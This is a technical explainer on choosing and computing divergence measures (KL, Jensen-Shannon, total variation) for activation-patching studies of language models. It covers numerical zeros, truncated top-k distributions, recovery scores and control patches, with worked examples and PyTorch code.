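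The distances can be drawn on a plane, with a straight line of length 0.386 from the corrupted run to the clean run. The patched run is 78% of the way along this line and 0.247 to one side of it. The even blend is 55% of the way along and only 0.043 to the side.

Any three distances that satisfy the triangle inequality fit on a flat sheet like this. With Jensen-Shannon distance, any number of runs fit into a Euclidean space with all their distances exact, so a researcher with hundreds of patched outputs can map or cluster them with standard geometric methods. Okamura notes that the triangle inequality can also speed up clustering and searches for near neighbors. But most points in the space don't correspond to any distribution, so the 78% is a position in the drawing, not the share of clean behavior that the patch restored.

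### Small changes: a quarter of KL

For small patches, JSD and KL contain almost the same information. KL is approximately ½ Σ d(v)²/p(v), where d(v) is the change in a token's probability. The midpoint is only half as far from each run as the runs are from each other, and halving d divides the sum by four. Each half of the JSD is then about a quarter of KL, and so is their average:

JSD ≈ ¼ KL, and distance ≈ ½ √KL.

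Österreicher and Vajda's formulas give the same factor when we compare the curvature of the two measures at the point where the distributions are equal. Endres and Schindelin approximate their metric by the square root of the chi-squared distance, which is proportional to the sum above.

KL for small changes is also half the variance of the logit shift, so JSD is about an eighth of that variance. The distance is then about 0.35 times the standard deviation of the logit shift. The table below scales the example's shift as before:

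| Fraction of the shift | JSD | JSD ÷ forward KL | Distance | ½ √forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00039 | 0.257 | 0.0196 | 0.0194 |
| 0.2 | 0.00167 | 0.262 | 0.0408 | 0.0398 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 0.276 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.0683 | 0.284 | 0.261 | 0.245 |

The factor of a quarter stays fairly accurate in this example, whereas half the variance was only 59% of forward KL at full strength. This is partly because four times JSD matches the average of forward and reverse KL through third order, so it lies between the two while the change is moderate.

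Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of a small shift, which makes it easier to compare across components. For example, doubling the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the distance by 2.08. The distances for separate small patches still can't be added to predict their joint effect, because the patches may shift the logits in opposing directions.

### Saturation

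The upper limit on JSD has a cost. Suppose the clean and patched runs choose between two tokens, and each run strongly prefers the token that the other avoids:

| Probability of each run's preferred token | KL (nats) | JSD (nats) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.368 | 0.607 |
| 0.99 | 4.50 | 0.637 | 0.798 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.692 | 0.832 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 0.693 | 0.833 |

KL keeps growing as the runs become more certain of different answers. JSD has almost stopped growing by the third row, because one sampled token is already enough, nearly every time, to tell which run produced it. Two patches that completely replace the clean answer therefore get almost the same JSD, even if one changed the logits much more.

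In denoising, JSD's saturation can hide partial restoration. Suppose the clean run gives Paris a probability of 99%, the corrupted run gives it one in a million, and a patch raises that to one in a thousand, with the remaining probability on Rome each time. Forward KL from the clean run falls by half, from 13.6 to 6.8 nats, while JSD falls only from 0.665 to 0.661. That small drop is accurate if the researcher wants to know whether the model's answers now resemble the clean ones, but KL or a logit difference is more sensitive for finding components that contribute to an answer but cannot restore it alone.

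JSD also saturates for individual tokens. In the earlier example, where a patch gives 5% of the probability to a very rare token, JSD is about 0.018 nats whether the token's original probability was one in a million or one in a billion. This prevents the exact size of a negligible probability from dominating the result, but it also means that JSD can't be used to distinguish a surprising new token from an almost impossible one.

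### No privileged reference

JSD is symmetric, so it doesn't require choosing a direction, but it also loses the clue that the gap between forward and reverse KL gives about which kind of change a patch made. For example, a patch that introduces "London" by moving the output distribution from P to Q gets the same JSD as one that suppresses "London" by moving it from Q to P.

The midpoint also changes with every patch, so JSD scores for two components weight the tokens differently, a drawback JSD partly shares with reverse KL. JSD also can't be interpreted simply as a prediction loss, because it measures the extra surprise from predicting tokens with the midpoint, a blend that neither run produced.

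### Software, names and units

The calculation can start from the same log-probabilities as KL. In PyTorch, with log_p and log_q computed as before:

```
log_m = torch.logaddexp(log_p, log_q) - math.log(2)
kl_p = (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_m)).sum(dim=-1)
kl_q = (log_q.exp() * (log_q - log_m)).sum(dim=-1)
jsd = 0.5 * (kl_p + kl_q)
distance = jsd.clamp(min=0).sqrt()
```

The first line averages probabilities while staying in log space. Averaging the logits or log-probabilities instead gives a different midpoint. In the example, the result after normalizing is 0.074 instead of 0.068, a difference small enough to miss. Rounding can produce tiny negative values, whose square root is undefined, so the last line replaces them with zero. For gradient-based patching, JSD is safer than the distance. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so automatic differentiation can return undefined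 values when the two runs are identical.

The function jensenshannon in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns the distance, so the user must square the result to get the divergence (JSD). It uses natural logarithms by default, which gives a distance of 0.261 between the clean and patched runs. With base 2, the distance between these runs is 0.314, and two distributions with no token in common have a distance of exactly 1.

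Two of the function's defaults can cause silent errors. It computes along the first axis of an array, so for a table with one row per position and one column per token, it compares columns instead of next-token distributions. Setting axis=1 fixes this. The function also rescales inputs that don't sum to 1. Log-probabilities are negative, and dividing them by their negative sum makes them positive, so the function treats them as probabilities. Given the example's log-probabilities, it would return a plausible but wrong value of about 0.167.

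A function's name doesn't reliably show whether it computes the divergence or its square root. In ELKI, a data-mining library, JensenShannonDivergenceDistance computes the divergence and SqrtJensenShannonDivergenceDistance computes its square root. In mothur, a program for studying microbial communities, the formula in *Square Root Jensen-Shannon Divergence* uses "JSD" for the square root. Briet and Harremoes call the square root the transmission metric. Österreicher and Vajda add the two KL terms without halving them, so their metric is √2 times as large as the usual square root, or 0.369 in the example.

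Changing the logarithm base scales the divergence and the distance by different factors. Converting from nats to bits divides the divergence by 0.693 but the distance by the square root of that, 0.833. Patching studies that use JSD should therefore state both the quantity and the base. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) does this, giving an average JSD of 0.3865 nats between clean and corrupted runs before patching. The distance between the clean and corrupted runs in the running example is 0.386, which could be mistaken for the same result, but their JSD is only 0.149 nats.

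## Zero, tiny and missing probabilities

Forward KL is infinite if any token has zero probability in the patched run but nonzero probability in the reference run, while a token with zero probability only in the reference run adds nothing. For reverse KL, the roles of the two runs are swapped.

Suppose the patch in the running example had also moved the entire 2% probability of "other" to Paris, making the patched output (0.42, 0.20, 0.38, 0). Total variation from the clean run is still 0.30. Reverse KL rises slightly, from 0.349 to 0.361 nats, and JSD rises from 0.068 to 0.073, but forward KL goes from 0.240 to infinity.

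The infinite value is correct as a statement about evidence. A single "other" token proves that a sample didn't come from the patched run, and the clean run produces one every 50 draws on average. No token proves that a sample didn't come from the clean run. But the infinite value is useless as a measure of the patch's effect. It doesn't reflect how the other 98% of the probability moved, and an infinite value at one position makes the average over a thousand prompts infinite.

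A common fix is a floor, a small number that stands in for the zero:

| Floor | Forward KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.27 | 0.071 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.073 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.55 | 0.073 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.69 | 0.073 |
| none | infinite | 0.073 |

Forward KL depends on the floor, and each thousandfold reduction in the floor adds 0.02 × ln 1000 ≈ 0.138 nats, without limit. If a second patch had a forward KL of 0.5, that would be larger than this patch's KL with a floor of 10⁻⁶ but smaller with a floor of 10⁻¹². A floored KL therefore means little unless the paper states the floor, and it is usually better to find out why the zero is there.

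### Where zeros come from

In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a zero, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive, but computers can't store arbitrarily small numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential underflows to zero once a logit is about 104 below the top one. In fp16, a common 16-bit format, any probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ becomes zero, and a large vocabulary has many such tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 10⁻⁷ in the clean run and 10⁻⁸ in the patched run. It should add about 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats to forward KL, but fp16 rounds the patched probability to zero and the KL becomes infinite.

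Converting the logits to 32-bit and applying log-softmax, as in the earlier code, removes these zeros. A token whose logit is 120 below the top one then gets a log-probability of about −120. If its reference probability is 0.02, it adds 0.02 × (120 − 3.9) ≈ 2.3 nats to forward KL. That is a lot for one token, but it comes from the model's logits rather than an arbitrary floor.

Masks produce zeros that log-softmax can't remove. Some software sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, for example to force a model to write valid code or to disable unused vocabulary entries. Tokens that both runs mask should add nothing to any divergence. But the PyTorch code given earlier for KL and JSD then subtracts infinity from infinity, or multiplies infinity by zero, and returns "not a number" (NaN). It does so even for the example above, where the JSD is 0.073. A small function that drops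 every term with zero weight fixes this:

```
def kl(log_a, log_b):
    a = log_a.exp()
    terms = a * (log_a - log_b)
    return terms.masked_fill(a == 0, 0.0).sum(dim=-1)
```

With the example's log-probabilities, kl(log_p, log_q) correctly returns infinity and kl(log_q, log_p) correctly returns 0.361. The JSD is the average of two calls to the function, each comparing one of the distributions with their midpoint. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which tracks how a model's predictions change from step to step, also computes KL terms only where the first probability is positive.

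If the result is still NaN, the logits themselves probably contain NaN or infinite values. No measure can give a valid result from such logits. Felicio found them in 10 of 12 runs using FP8, an 8-bit number format, and excluded those runs as software failures.

Sampling filters are another source of zeros. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest. With a top-p of 0.85, the clean run keeps only Paris and Rome, while the original patched run, (0.40, 0.20, 0.38, 0.02), keeps Paris, London and Rome. Filtering raises forward KL from 0.240 to 0.491 and makes reverse KL infinite, without any change to the model. Researchers should compute divergences from the logits before filtering, unless they want to know how the patch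 affects the text that a particular decoder can generate.

### Sixteen-bit logits and ties

Converting logits to 32-bit can't restore precision already lost in the model's output layer. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. Underflow is rare in bf16, but logits of typical size are rounded coarsely, in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats according to Felicio.

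Two tokens with slightly different logits can therefore be exactly tied after rounding. On a grid of 0.25 nats, one could have been up to 1.28 times as likely as the other before rounding. In Felicio's models, the two leading tokens tied exactly at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy generation steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. Software breaks such ties by a rule unrelated to the prompt, such as taking the token with the lower vocabulary number. A patch that moves either tied logit by a single grid step can then change which token ranks first.

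Felicio found that most flips caused by the smallest perturbations involve ties, and rescored most of the models with a 32-bit output layer before analyzing how close the leading tokens were. Patching studies that count changed answers could also rescore this way, since only the last matrix multiplication needs the higher precision. KL, JSD and total variation don't depend on how the software breaks a tie.

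The grid does distort KL in another way when a patch is weak. Suppose a patch raises half of the likely tokens' logits by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01. KL should be half the variance of these shifts, or 0.00005 nats. On a grid of 0.125, about 8% of the logits cross to the next grid point and jump by 0.125, while the rest don't move. Half the variance is then about 0.0006 nats, roughly 12 times the correct value. This calculation assumes that many tokens share the probability. With only a few likely tokens, most positions would show no change and a few would show a KL that is far too large. In either case, if the KL values of the components being ranked are all around 0.001 nats or less, the ranking may mostly reflect rounding error.

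### When only the top tokens are available

Sometimes the small probabilities are missing. Patching needs access to a model's internals, so the full logits exist at some point, but researchers often keep only the largest values. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) describes this as normal for text generated in production training systems, which store the top-k probabilities and the sum of the rest.

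The main reason is storage. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which compares compressed models with their originals, gives figures for a Qwen model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. One full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes in 16-bit form, while the top 60 tokens take 480 bytes. Over a million positions, the full distributions take roughly 500 gigabytes and the top 60 tokens take less than half a gigabyte.

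Truncation doesn't necessarily save time. *JuDi* (2026) found that, with the logits already in memory, KL over the full vocabulary ran 1.8 times as fast as the fastest top-k version, because finding and gathering the top tokens took longer than summing over the full vocabulary. If the logits don't all fit in memory, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) shows how to compute the exact softmax denominator by processing the vocabulary in chunks and keeping a running total. Many patching experiments score only one answer position per prompt. The reference distributions for 1,000 prompts would then take up about half a gigabyte, so there is little reason to truncate them.

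Tokens missing from truncated data should not automatically count as zeros. A token outside a top-k list can have a probability of up to 1/(k + 1), because k other tokens are at least as likely. That limit is 1.5% for a top-64 list and 33% for a top-2 list.

### Putting the rest in one bucket

The most careful way to handle a truncated list is to group all unlisted tokens into one extra token, the tail bucket, and give it the remaining probability. This grouping can lower KL but never raise it, and there is an exact formula for the reduction.

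Let T be the set of unlisted tokens, with total probability p(T) in the reference run and q(T) in the patched run. The probability of an unlisted token v is the total for the tail times the token's share of it, p(v) = p(T) × p(v | T), and the same holds for q. The logarithm of p(v)/q(v) therefore splits into ln(p(T)/q(T)), which is the same for every unlisted token, and ln(p(v | T)/q(v | T)). Averaging over all tokens gives

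KL(p || q) = KL with the bucket + p(T) × KL(p(· | T) || q(· | T)).

The last term is the KL divergence inside the tail, weighted by how often the reference run picks a tail token. It can't be negative, by Gibbs' inequality. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this result and points out that the bucket loses nothing if the tail is a single token. It also loses nothing if the patch scales the probabilities of all tail tokens by the same factor.

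In the running example, with the original patched run, suppose the list contains only the clean run's top two tokens, Paris and Rome. London and "other" go into the bucket, whose probability is 0.10 in the clean run and 0.40 in the patched run. Forward KL is then 0.226 instead of 0.240. Inside the bucket, the shares are 0.80 and 0.20 in the clean run and 0.95 and 0.05 in the patched run. The KL between these shares is 0.140, and multiplying it by the bucket's clean-run probability of 0.10 gives the missing 0.014.

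With the changed patch that wipes out "other", the same bucket gives a forward KL of 0.202, even though the true value is infinite. A small bucketed KL therefore doesn't guarantee that the full KL is small, as *Trapped by Their Own Rollouts* (2026) stresses. This is true even if the list covers nearly all of the probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that a model's top 16 tokens hold most of the probability, but *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) notes that a small tail can still hide a large divergence if the patch rearranges the tokens inside it.

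Felicio measured how much the bucket loses in practice on 1,312 compressed or perturbed models, with 4,096 positions each and a bucket holding everything outside the original model's top 64 tokens. KL over the full vocabulary was a median 1.003 times the bucketed value, and for 5% of the models it was more than 1.11 times as large. The loss showed no trend with the size of the divergence. This is reassuring for forward KL, but compression disturbs logits all over the vocabulary somewhat like random noise. A patch can instead bring in one specific token from far down the list, which Felicio's check doesn't cover.

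Grouping tokens into a bucket is most likely to distort reverse KL. The earlier patch moves 5% of the probability to a token that had one in a million. If the tokens outside the reference's list had a combined probability of 0.1% before the patch, that token is counted with them, and the increase is measured from 0.1% instead of one in a million. Reverse KL falls from 0.49 to 0.15 nats, while forward KL only falls from 0.051 to 0.047.

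Listing the top tokens of both runs solves this. *LESS Is More* (2026) uses this approach for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps. It compares the predictions at consecutive steps by JSD over the union of both top-k lists, plus one symbol for all other tokens. With patching, however, each patch gets its own list, and *Trapped by Their Own Rollouts* warns that bucketed scores are comparable only if they use the same grouping. To compare many patches of one prompt, a researcher can first collect the top tokens of every run, then use the combined list for every comparison.

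Computing the bucket's probability by subtracting the listed probabilities from 1 in 32-bit arithmetic leaves an error of about 10⁻⁷, so a bucket probability smaller than that can come out as zero or negative. When the logits are available, summing the unlisted tokens' probabilities directly in log space avoids this.

Spreading the leftover probability evenly over the unlisted tokens gives the same KL as putting it in one bucket, because each unlisted token then has the same share of the tail in both models and the last term of the formula is zero. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* compares these two treatments for the rate at which the divergence changes during training, where they can give different results.

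A better correction is to sample from the tail. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* computes the listed tokens' contribution exactly and estimates the rest from randomly drawn tail tokens, which gives the full KL on average. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* estimates the entire sum by sampling, and cautions that a single estimate can be negative and that replacing negative values with zero introduces a bias.

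### Renormalizing the lists

Many papers drop the tail and rescale the listed probabilities to sum to 1. Unlike grouping the tail into one bucket, rescaling can either raise or lower the divergence, and the result depends on which list the paper uses.

The simplest version rescales both runs over the reference's top-k tokens. In the running example, using the clean run's top two tokens gives Paris 0.667 and Rome 0.333 in both runs, so every divergence is exactly zero. The patch moved probability to London but kept the ratio of Paris to Rome, so rescaling over those two tokens erases the entire effect. *Displacement Is Not Direction* instead rescales each model over its own top-k tokens and sums over the reference's list, so London's gain would still affect the result.

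Using the union of both top-k lists also keeps London in the comparison. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) edited facts in Llama-3-8B and measured how the edits changed its answers to prompts about other facts. They looked up the actual probability of every token in the union under both models, rescaled the probabilities, and put a floor of 10⁻¹² inside the logarithms. The cutoff hardly mattered. For prompts worded like the edited ones, the average JSD was 0.290 with lists of 20 tokens, 0.293 with 50 and 0.294 with 100, while total variation rose from 0.561 to 0.568. The difference between similarly and differently worded prompts was about the same at each length.

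That method needs the probability of each listed token under both models. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead uses only each model's own top 64 tokens to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. It gives a token that appears on only one list a probability of zero on the other, and rescales each list separately. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* does the same with its logged top-k predictions. Both papers use JSD, which stays finite, whereas KL would be infinite in at least one direction whenever the lists differ.

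Wei and colleagues call their method an approximation that doesn't recover the missing probabilities. Its error depends on the probabilities of the tokens that appear on only one list. At the positions where their models differed most, the two top-64 lists still shared 43 to 57 tokens on average, and no token missing from a list can have a probability above about 1.5%. With very short lists, the error can be huge. The next table shows the result of each method for the original patched run with top-2 lists, which are Paris and Rome for the clean run and Paris and London for the patched run.

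| Method | Used by | Forward KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| Reference's list plus tail bucket | Felicio | 0.226 | 0.063 |
| Union of both lists plus tail bucket | *LESS Is More* | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| Reference's list, rescaled | | 0 | 0 |
| Union with real probabilities, rescaled | Rizwan and colleagues | 0.245 | 0.070 |
| Union padded with zeros, each list rescaled | Wei and colleagues | infinite | 0.289 |

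The union with a bucket is exact here only because one token is left over. Padding with zeros more than quadruples the JSD because it sets Rome's probability to 0 in the patched run, where it is actually 0.20, and London's to 0 in the clean run, where it is actually 0.08.

The papers use longer lists, so their errors should be much smaller, but the choice between a tail bucket and rescaling can still matter. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) tested both in distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's output distribution. When the list held the student's top-k tokens, shorter lists made the student's predictions more spread out with a tail bucket but had little effect with rescaling, at least early in training. When the list held the teacher's tokens, the early pattern was reversed. A study that reports a truncated divergence should state the length of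 the list, whose tokens it contains, and how the study handled the remaining tokens.

### Smoothing, or switching to JSD

Additive smoothing adds a small constant to every probability and then rescales. It works well for a handful of categories, but a language model's vocabulary is so large that the constants add up. With 248,320 tokens, a constant of 10⁻⁶ adds 0.248 in total, so about a fifth of the smoothed probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary. A constant of 10⁻¹² barely changes the distribution but, like the floor in the first table, it sets the value of any term that would have been infinite. Smoothing both runs also makes them look more alike, because it adds the same constant to both.

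If a zero remains after all the numerical fixes, such as one from a mask, the clean run's total probability on the excluded tokens and the forward KL over the remaining tokens are together more informative than a smoothed KL. Neither number depends on a floor. In the changed example, the patched run excludes tokens with a total probability of 0.02 in the clean run. After the clean run is rescaled over the remaining three tokens, forward KL is 0.236 nats.

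JSD is always finite, so it needs no constant. If a token has a probability of 0.02 in one run and a smaller probability or zero in the other, it adds at most ½ × 0.02 × ln 2 ≈ 0.007 nats. This is why a floor hardly affects JSD. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* reports that adding 10⁻¹² inside the logarithms didn't change the results. The drawback is that JSD barely distinguishes a very small probability from zero.

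In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, and patched activations to find the layers through which the hints changed the models' movie recommendations. They scored the patches by JSD over the full vocabulary rather than KL, because near-zero probabilities can make KL arbitrarily large. In the high-divergence samples they inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for more than 90% of the JSD, so the score for those samples came mostly from tokens that the models might actually produce.

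## References, scales and controls for a patching effect

In the running example, KL(clean || patched) is 0.240 nats. To tell whether the patch helped, we have to compare this number with how far the corrupted output was from the clean one before patching. A patching effect includes this comparison.

### The effect in nats and as a share

Zhang and Nanda define the effect as the drop in KL from the clean run:

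effect = KL(clean || corrupted) − KL(clean || patched).

For the example, this is 0.752 − 0.240 = 0.512 nats. A positive effect means the patch brought the output closer to the clean one, and a negative effect means it pushed the output further away. An effect of zero is ambiguous, because the patch may have changed nothing or may have replaced one wrong distribution with another that is equally far from the clean one. KL(corrupted || patched) distinguishes these cases, because it is zero only if the output didn't change.

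Zhang and Nanda leave the KL effect in nats, but they divide the logit-difference effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The same division for KL gives

recovery = 1 − KL(clean || patched) / KL(clean || corrupted),

which is 1 − 0.240/0.752 = 68%. The normalized logit difference for the same patch is 100%, because the Paris–Rome difference is back at ln 2.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses a score of this form to search for circuits, which are small sets of connections that suffice for one behaviour. A trained agent removes connections, or edges, from GPT-2 small. The model runs on the clean prompt, but every removed edge carries its activation from the corrupted run. The score is

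f = 1 − KL / KL_cut,

where KL is the divergence between the full model and what the agent has left of it, and KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every edge. A score of 1 means that the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's distribution exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The formula writes KL without its arguments, so anyone reusing it has to choose a direction and state it.

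Neither formula has a lower limit. The broken patch from the first section, with output (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70), has a KL of 1.316 nats from the clean run, so its recovery is −75%. Its normalized logit difference is +74%. The patch makes Paris and Rome equally likely, which is most of the way from Rome being seven times as likely to Paris being twice as likely.

The top of the scale can also be unattainable. Khadka's agent works with only the 3,000 edges, out of roughly 32,000 in the model, that a gradient-based estimate ranks highest. Keeping all 3,000 gives a score between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the behaviour, so 0.85 can be the best possible score for one behaviour and a poor one for another. Khadka therefore sets a separate target for each training behaviour, slightly below its best possible score.

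### What a percentage means

Any measure of the gap to the clean run can go through the same division, and the results for a single patch differ widely:

| Measure | Gap before patching | Gap after patching | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris–Rome logit difference | 2.64 | 0 | 100% |
| Forward KL | 0.752 | 0.240 | 68% |
| Probability of Paris | 0.50 | 0.20 | 60% |
| JSD | 0.149 | 0.068 | 54% |
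| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Reverse KL | 0.554 | 0.349 | 37% |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.386 | 0.261 | 32% |

Part of the disagreement comes from London, which the logit difference leaves out and reverse KL weights heavily. The rest comes from how each measure changes with the logit shift. If a different patch moved every logit exactly halfway from its corrupted value to its clean value, the normalized logit difference would be 50%, but KL recovery would be 72%. Near the clean run, KL grows with the square of the logit shift, so halving the remaining shift removes about three quarters of the KL. Taking the square root of both KL values before dividing gives 48%, which is closer to what most readers would expect for a halfway patch.

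A KL recovery of 68% therefore doesn't mean that the patch accounts for two thirds of the effect. Within one prompt, the division doesn't change the ranking of components because they all share the same denominator. Across prompts, it can change the ranking because a prompt whose clean and corrupted outputs barely differ counts as much as one whose outputs differ greatly.

### Comparing the patched run with both endpoints

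Some patching work uses KL(corrupted || patched) alone as its measure of importance. This plain KL shows how far the patch moved the output, in any direction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* points out that it can therefore rate a connection as important when patching it moves the output away from both the corrupted and the clean distribution. The paper instead tests a directional KL:

directional KL = KL(corrupted || patched) − KL(clean || patched).

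The first term grows as the output leaves the corrupted run, and the second shrinks as it approaches the clean run. In that study the "clean" output comes from a model with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to its activations, and the "corrupted" one comes from the same model without it. In the running example, the measures are:

| Output | KL(corrupted \|\| output) | KL(clean \|\| output) | Directional KL |
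|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0.752 | −0.752 |
| Patched run | 0.645 | 0.240 | 0.404 |
| Broken patch | 1.291 | 1.316 | −0.025 |
| Clean run | 0.554 | 0 | 0.554 |

The broken patch has the largest effect under plain KL, more than twice that of perfectly restoring the clean output. Directional KL ranks the four outputs sensibly.

It has a weakness of its own, which shows up when the two sums are written out. The terms that don't involve the patched run are the same for every patch. What remains is

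Σ ( clean(v) − corrupted(v) ) ln patched(v).

The weights on the logarithms sum to zero, so the softmax denominator cancels and the logits can replace the log-probabilities. Apart from a constant, directional KL is a weighted sum of logits. In the example, the weights are +0.50 for Paris, −0.40 for Rome, −0.07 for London and −0.03 for "other". The ordinary logit difference has weights of +1 for Paris, −1 for Rome and 0 for everything else, so the two measures are similar when the prompts differ mainly in two answers.

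This may be why *What Drives Representation Steering?* reports only marginal differences between circuits found with directional KL and with logit difference. The paper keeps logit difference as its main measure. The algebra also shows that directional KL ignores any token that is equally likely in the clean and corrupted runs, however much the patch raises its logit. London is almost equally likely in both, and even the broken patch covers 56% of the range between the corrupted and clean runs. Reporting the two KL values separately avoids this problem, because a patch that moves the output away from both runs then gives two large values instead of one small difference.

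### What the corrupted run contributes

The corrupted output sets the zero of the recovery scale, so changing the corruption changes the score even if the patched output stays the same. If a vaguer prompt, "The building is in", replaced the Colosseum prompt and gave (0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10), the corrupted output's KL from the clean run would be 0.278 nats. A patched output at 0.240 nats would then have a recovery of 14% instead of 68%.

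Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, made this point for tests of whole circuits. They list six choices that such a test involves:

- how finely the researcher divides the model;
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single connection or an entire path;
- what value to put in its place;
- at which token positions;
- whether to destroy a clean signal or restore one;
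- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Researchers who compared seven earlier studies found that each used a different combination of methods. When they tested published circuits, seemingly small changes of method often changed the score considerably. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

The replacement value determines what information is removed. Setting an activation to zero removes everything, including what the component does for every prompt, and zero is an arbitrary value that the activation may never come near. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts, or its value from one other prompt, removes only what varies between prompts, so a circuit can pass the test without containing the parts that handle grammar.

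The last two choices also interact. If a researcher copies clean activations for a circuit into a corrupted run, some of the clean signal can continue through connections outside the circuit. Starting from a clean run and corrupting everything outside the circuit prevents this. Khadka's score uses the second method, so a score of 0.9 and a 90% recovery from restoring one component measure different things.

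Corrupting the prompt with noise can distort scores more severely. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighboring MLP layers, which sit between attention layers. The largest effect was two to five times as high with noise as with the subject swapped for a similar one. They also studied an attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that this head helps by signaling the repeated name. With noise, the head had a negative effect under KL and the probability metric, and a less strongly negative one under logit difference. With swapped names, the negative effect disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the head's normal behavior, because the head reads the noised input directly and its usual attention pattern largely vanished.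 If that is right, the corruption produced the negative KL effect, which is therefore weak evidence of what the head normally does.

### Control patches

A large effect can come from a bug, from a component that reacts strongly to any disturbance, or from information in the copied activation. These possibilities need separate controls.

The simplest control is an identity patch, which copies a run's own activation back into the same place. In exact arithmetic, KL(unpatched || patched) is then zero. A large value points to a bug, such as saving an activation at one position and restoring it at another, while a small value reflects the setup's numerical error. Because KL can't be negative, these errors don't cancel when averaged over many prompts. If an identity patch has an average KL of 0.0004 nats, a component at 0.0005 is barely distinguishable from no effect. The opposite control copies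 every activation at one layer, at all positions, from the clean run into the corrupted run. The later layers then receive only clean inputs, so recovery should be 100%.

Random activations test whether the component is simply sensitive. They should differ from the original by as much as the real patch does. If h is the corrupted run's activation and a is the clean one, a norm-matched control uses

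h + ‖a − h‖ u,

where u is a random direction of length 1. Matching the length of the change matters more than matching the length of the activation, because two activations of equal length can be close together or far apart. Dura and colleagues include a random-activation control in their chain-of-thought experiments.

Random directions can be misleading controls because a model's activations usually vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A change of length 5 is half a standard deviation along the first and 50 standard deviations along the second. A random direction almost always has some component along the low-variance directions, so a norm-matched control can push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. The control may have a large effect for that reason alone, making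 a genuine patch look weak by comparison.

Activations from unrelated prompts avoid most of this problem. A researcher could copy the same component's activation from "The recipe needs two" into the Colosseum run. The model really produces this activation, but it carries no information about the Eiffel Tower. This control is especially useful for KL recovery, because a patch can raise recovery without restoring anything. The corrupted run is confident in Rome, and anything that weakens this confidence tends to bring the output closer to the clean one. If a patch gave each of the four entries a probability of 0.25, KL from the clean run would be 0.438 nats, a recovery of 42%, and the normalized logit difference would be 74%. With a real vocabulary, an even spread over all tokens would be much further from the clean run, but a patch that leaves the model undecided among a few plausible cities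 could still raise recovery. If unrelated activations gave a recovery of 42% here, only the remaining 26 percentage points of the patch's 68% would be evidence of information about the Eiffel Tower.

Another control keeps the activations but randomizes where they are patched. Khadka replaces each circuit with a random set of the same number of edges, and the random sets scored 0.00 for all seven behaviours that the agent hadn't trained on. The scores use each behaviour's own measure of success, which is a logit difference for six of the seven. They support the claim that the particular edges matter, but they don't show what KL score a random set would get.

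Zhang's work on sparse control, which steers models through a few activations, uses randomly chosen sites as a baseline. Zhang measures the remaining error relative to the intended change, where 0 means the output reached its target and 1 is the error with no intervention. On the task with the two names, random sites left an error of 0.747, compared with 0.201 for one of Zhang's two selection methods. On multiple-choice questions, random sites were on average worse than no intervention, with errors of 1.209 and 1.167 for two groups of subjects. The standard deviations over three repetitions were 0.949 and 1.141, so a single random draw is nearly useless as a control. Random sites are also a weak baseline, since simply taking the top-ranked sites left an error of 0.240 on the first task.

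### Activations the model never produces

Even a natural activation can be unnatural in its new surroundings. A patched run combines one part of the clean run with the rest of the corrupted run, and later layers may get a combination that no real prompt would produce. *reward-lens* includes a check for this, based on *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). It fits the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of activations from ordinary, unpatched inputs and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation h:

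d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This is a distance in standard deviations that accounts for how the dimensions vary together. The two changes of length 5 above would be at distances of 0.5 and 50 from the mean. The library adds a reliability score without changing the measured effect.

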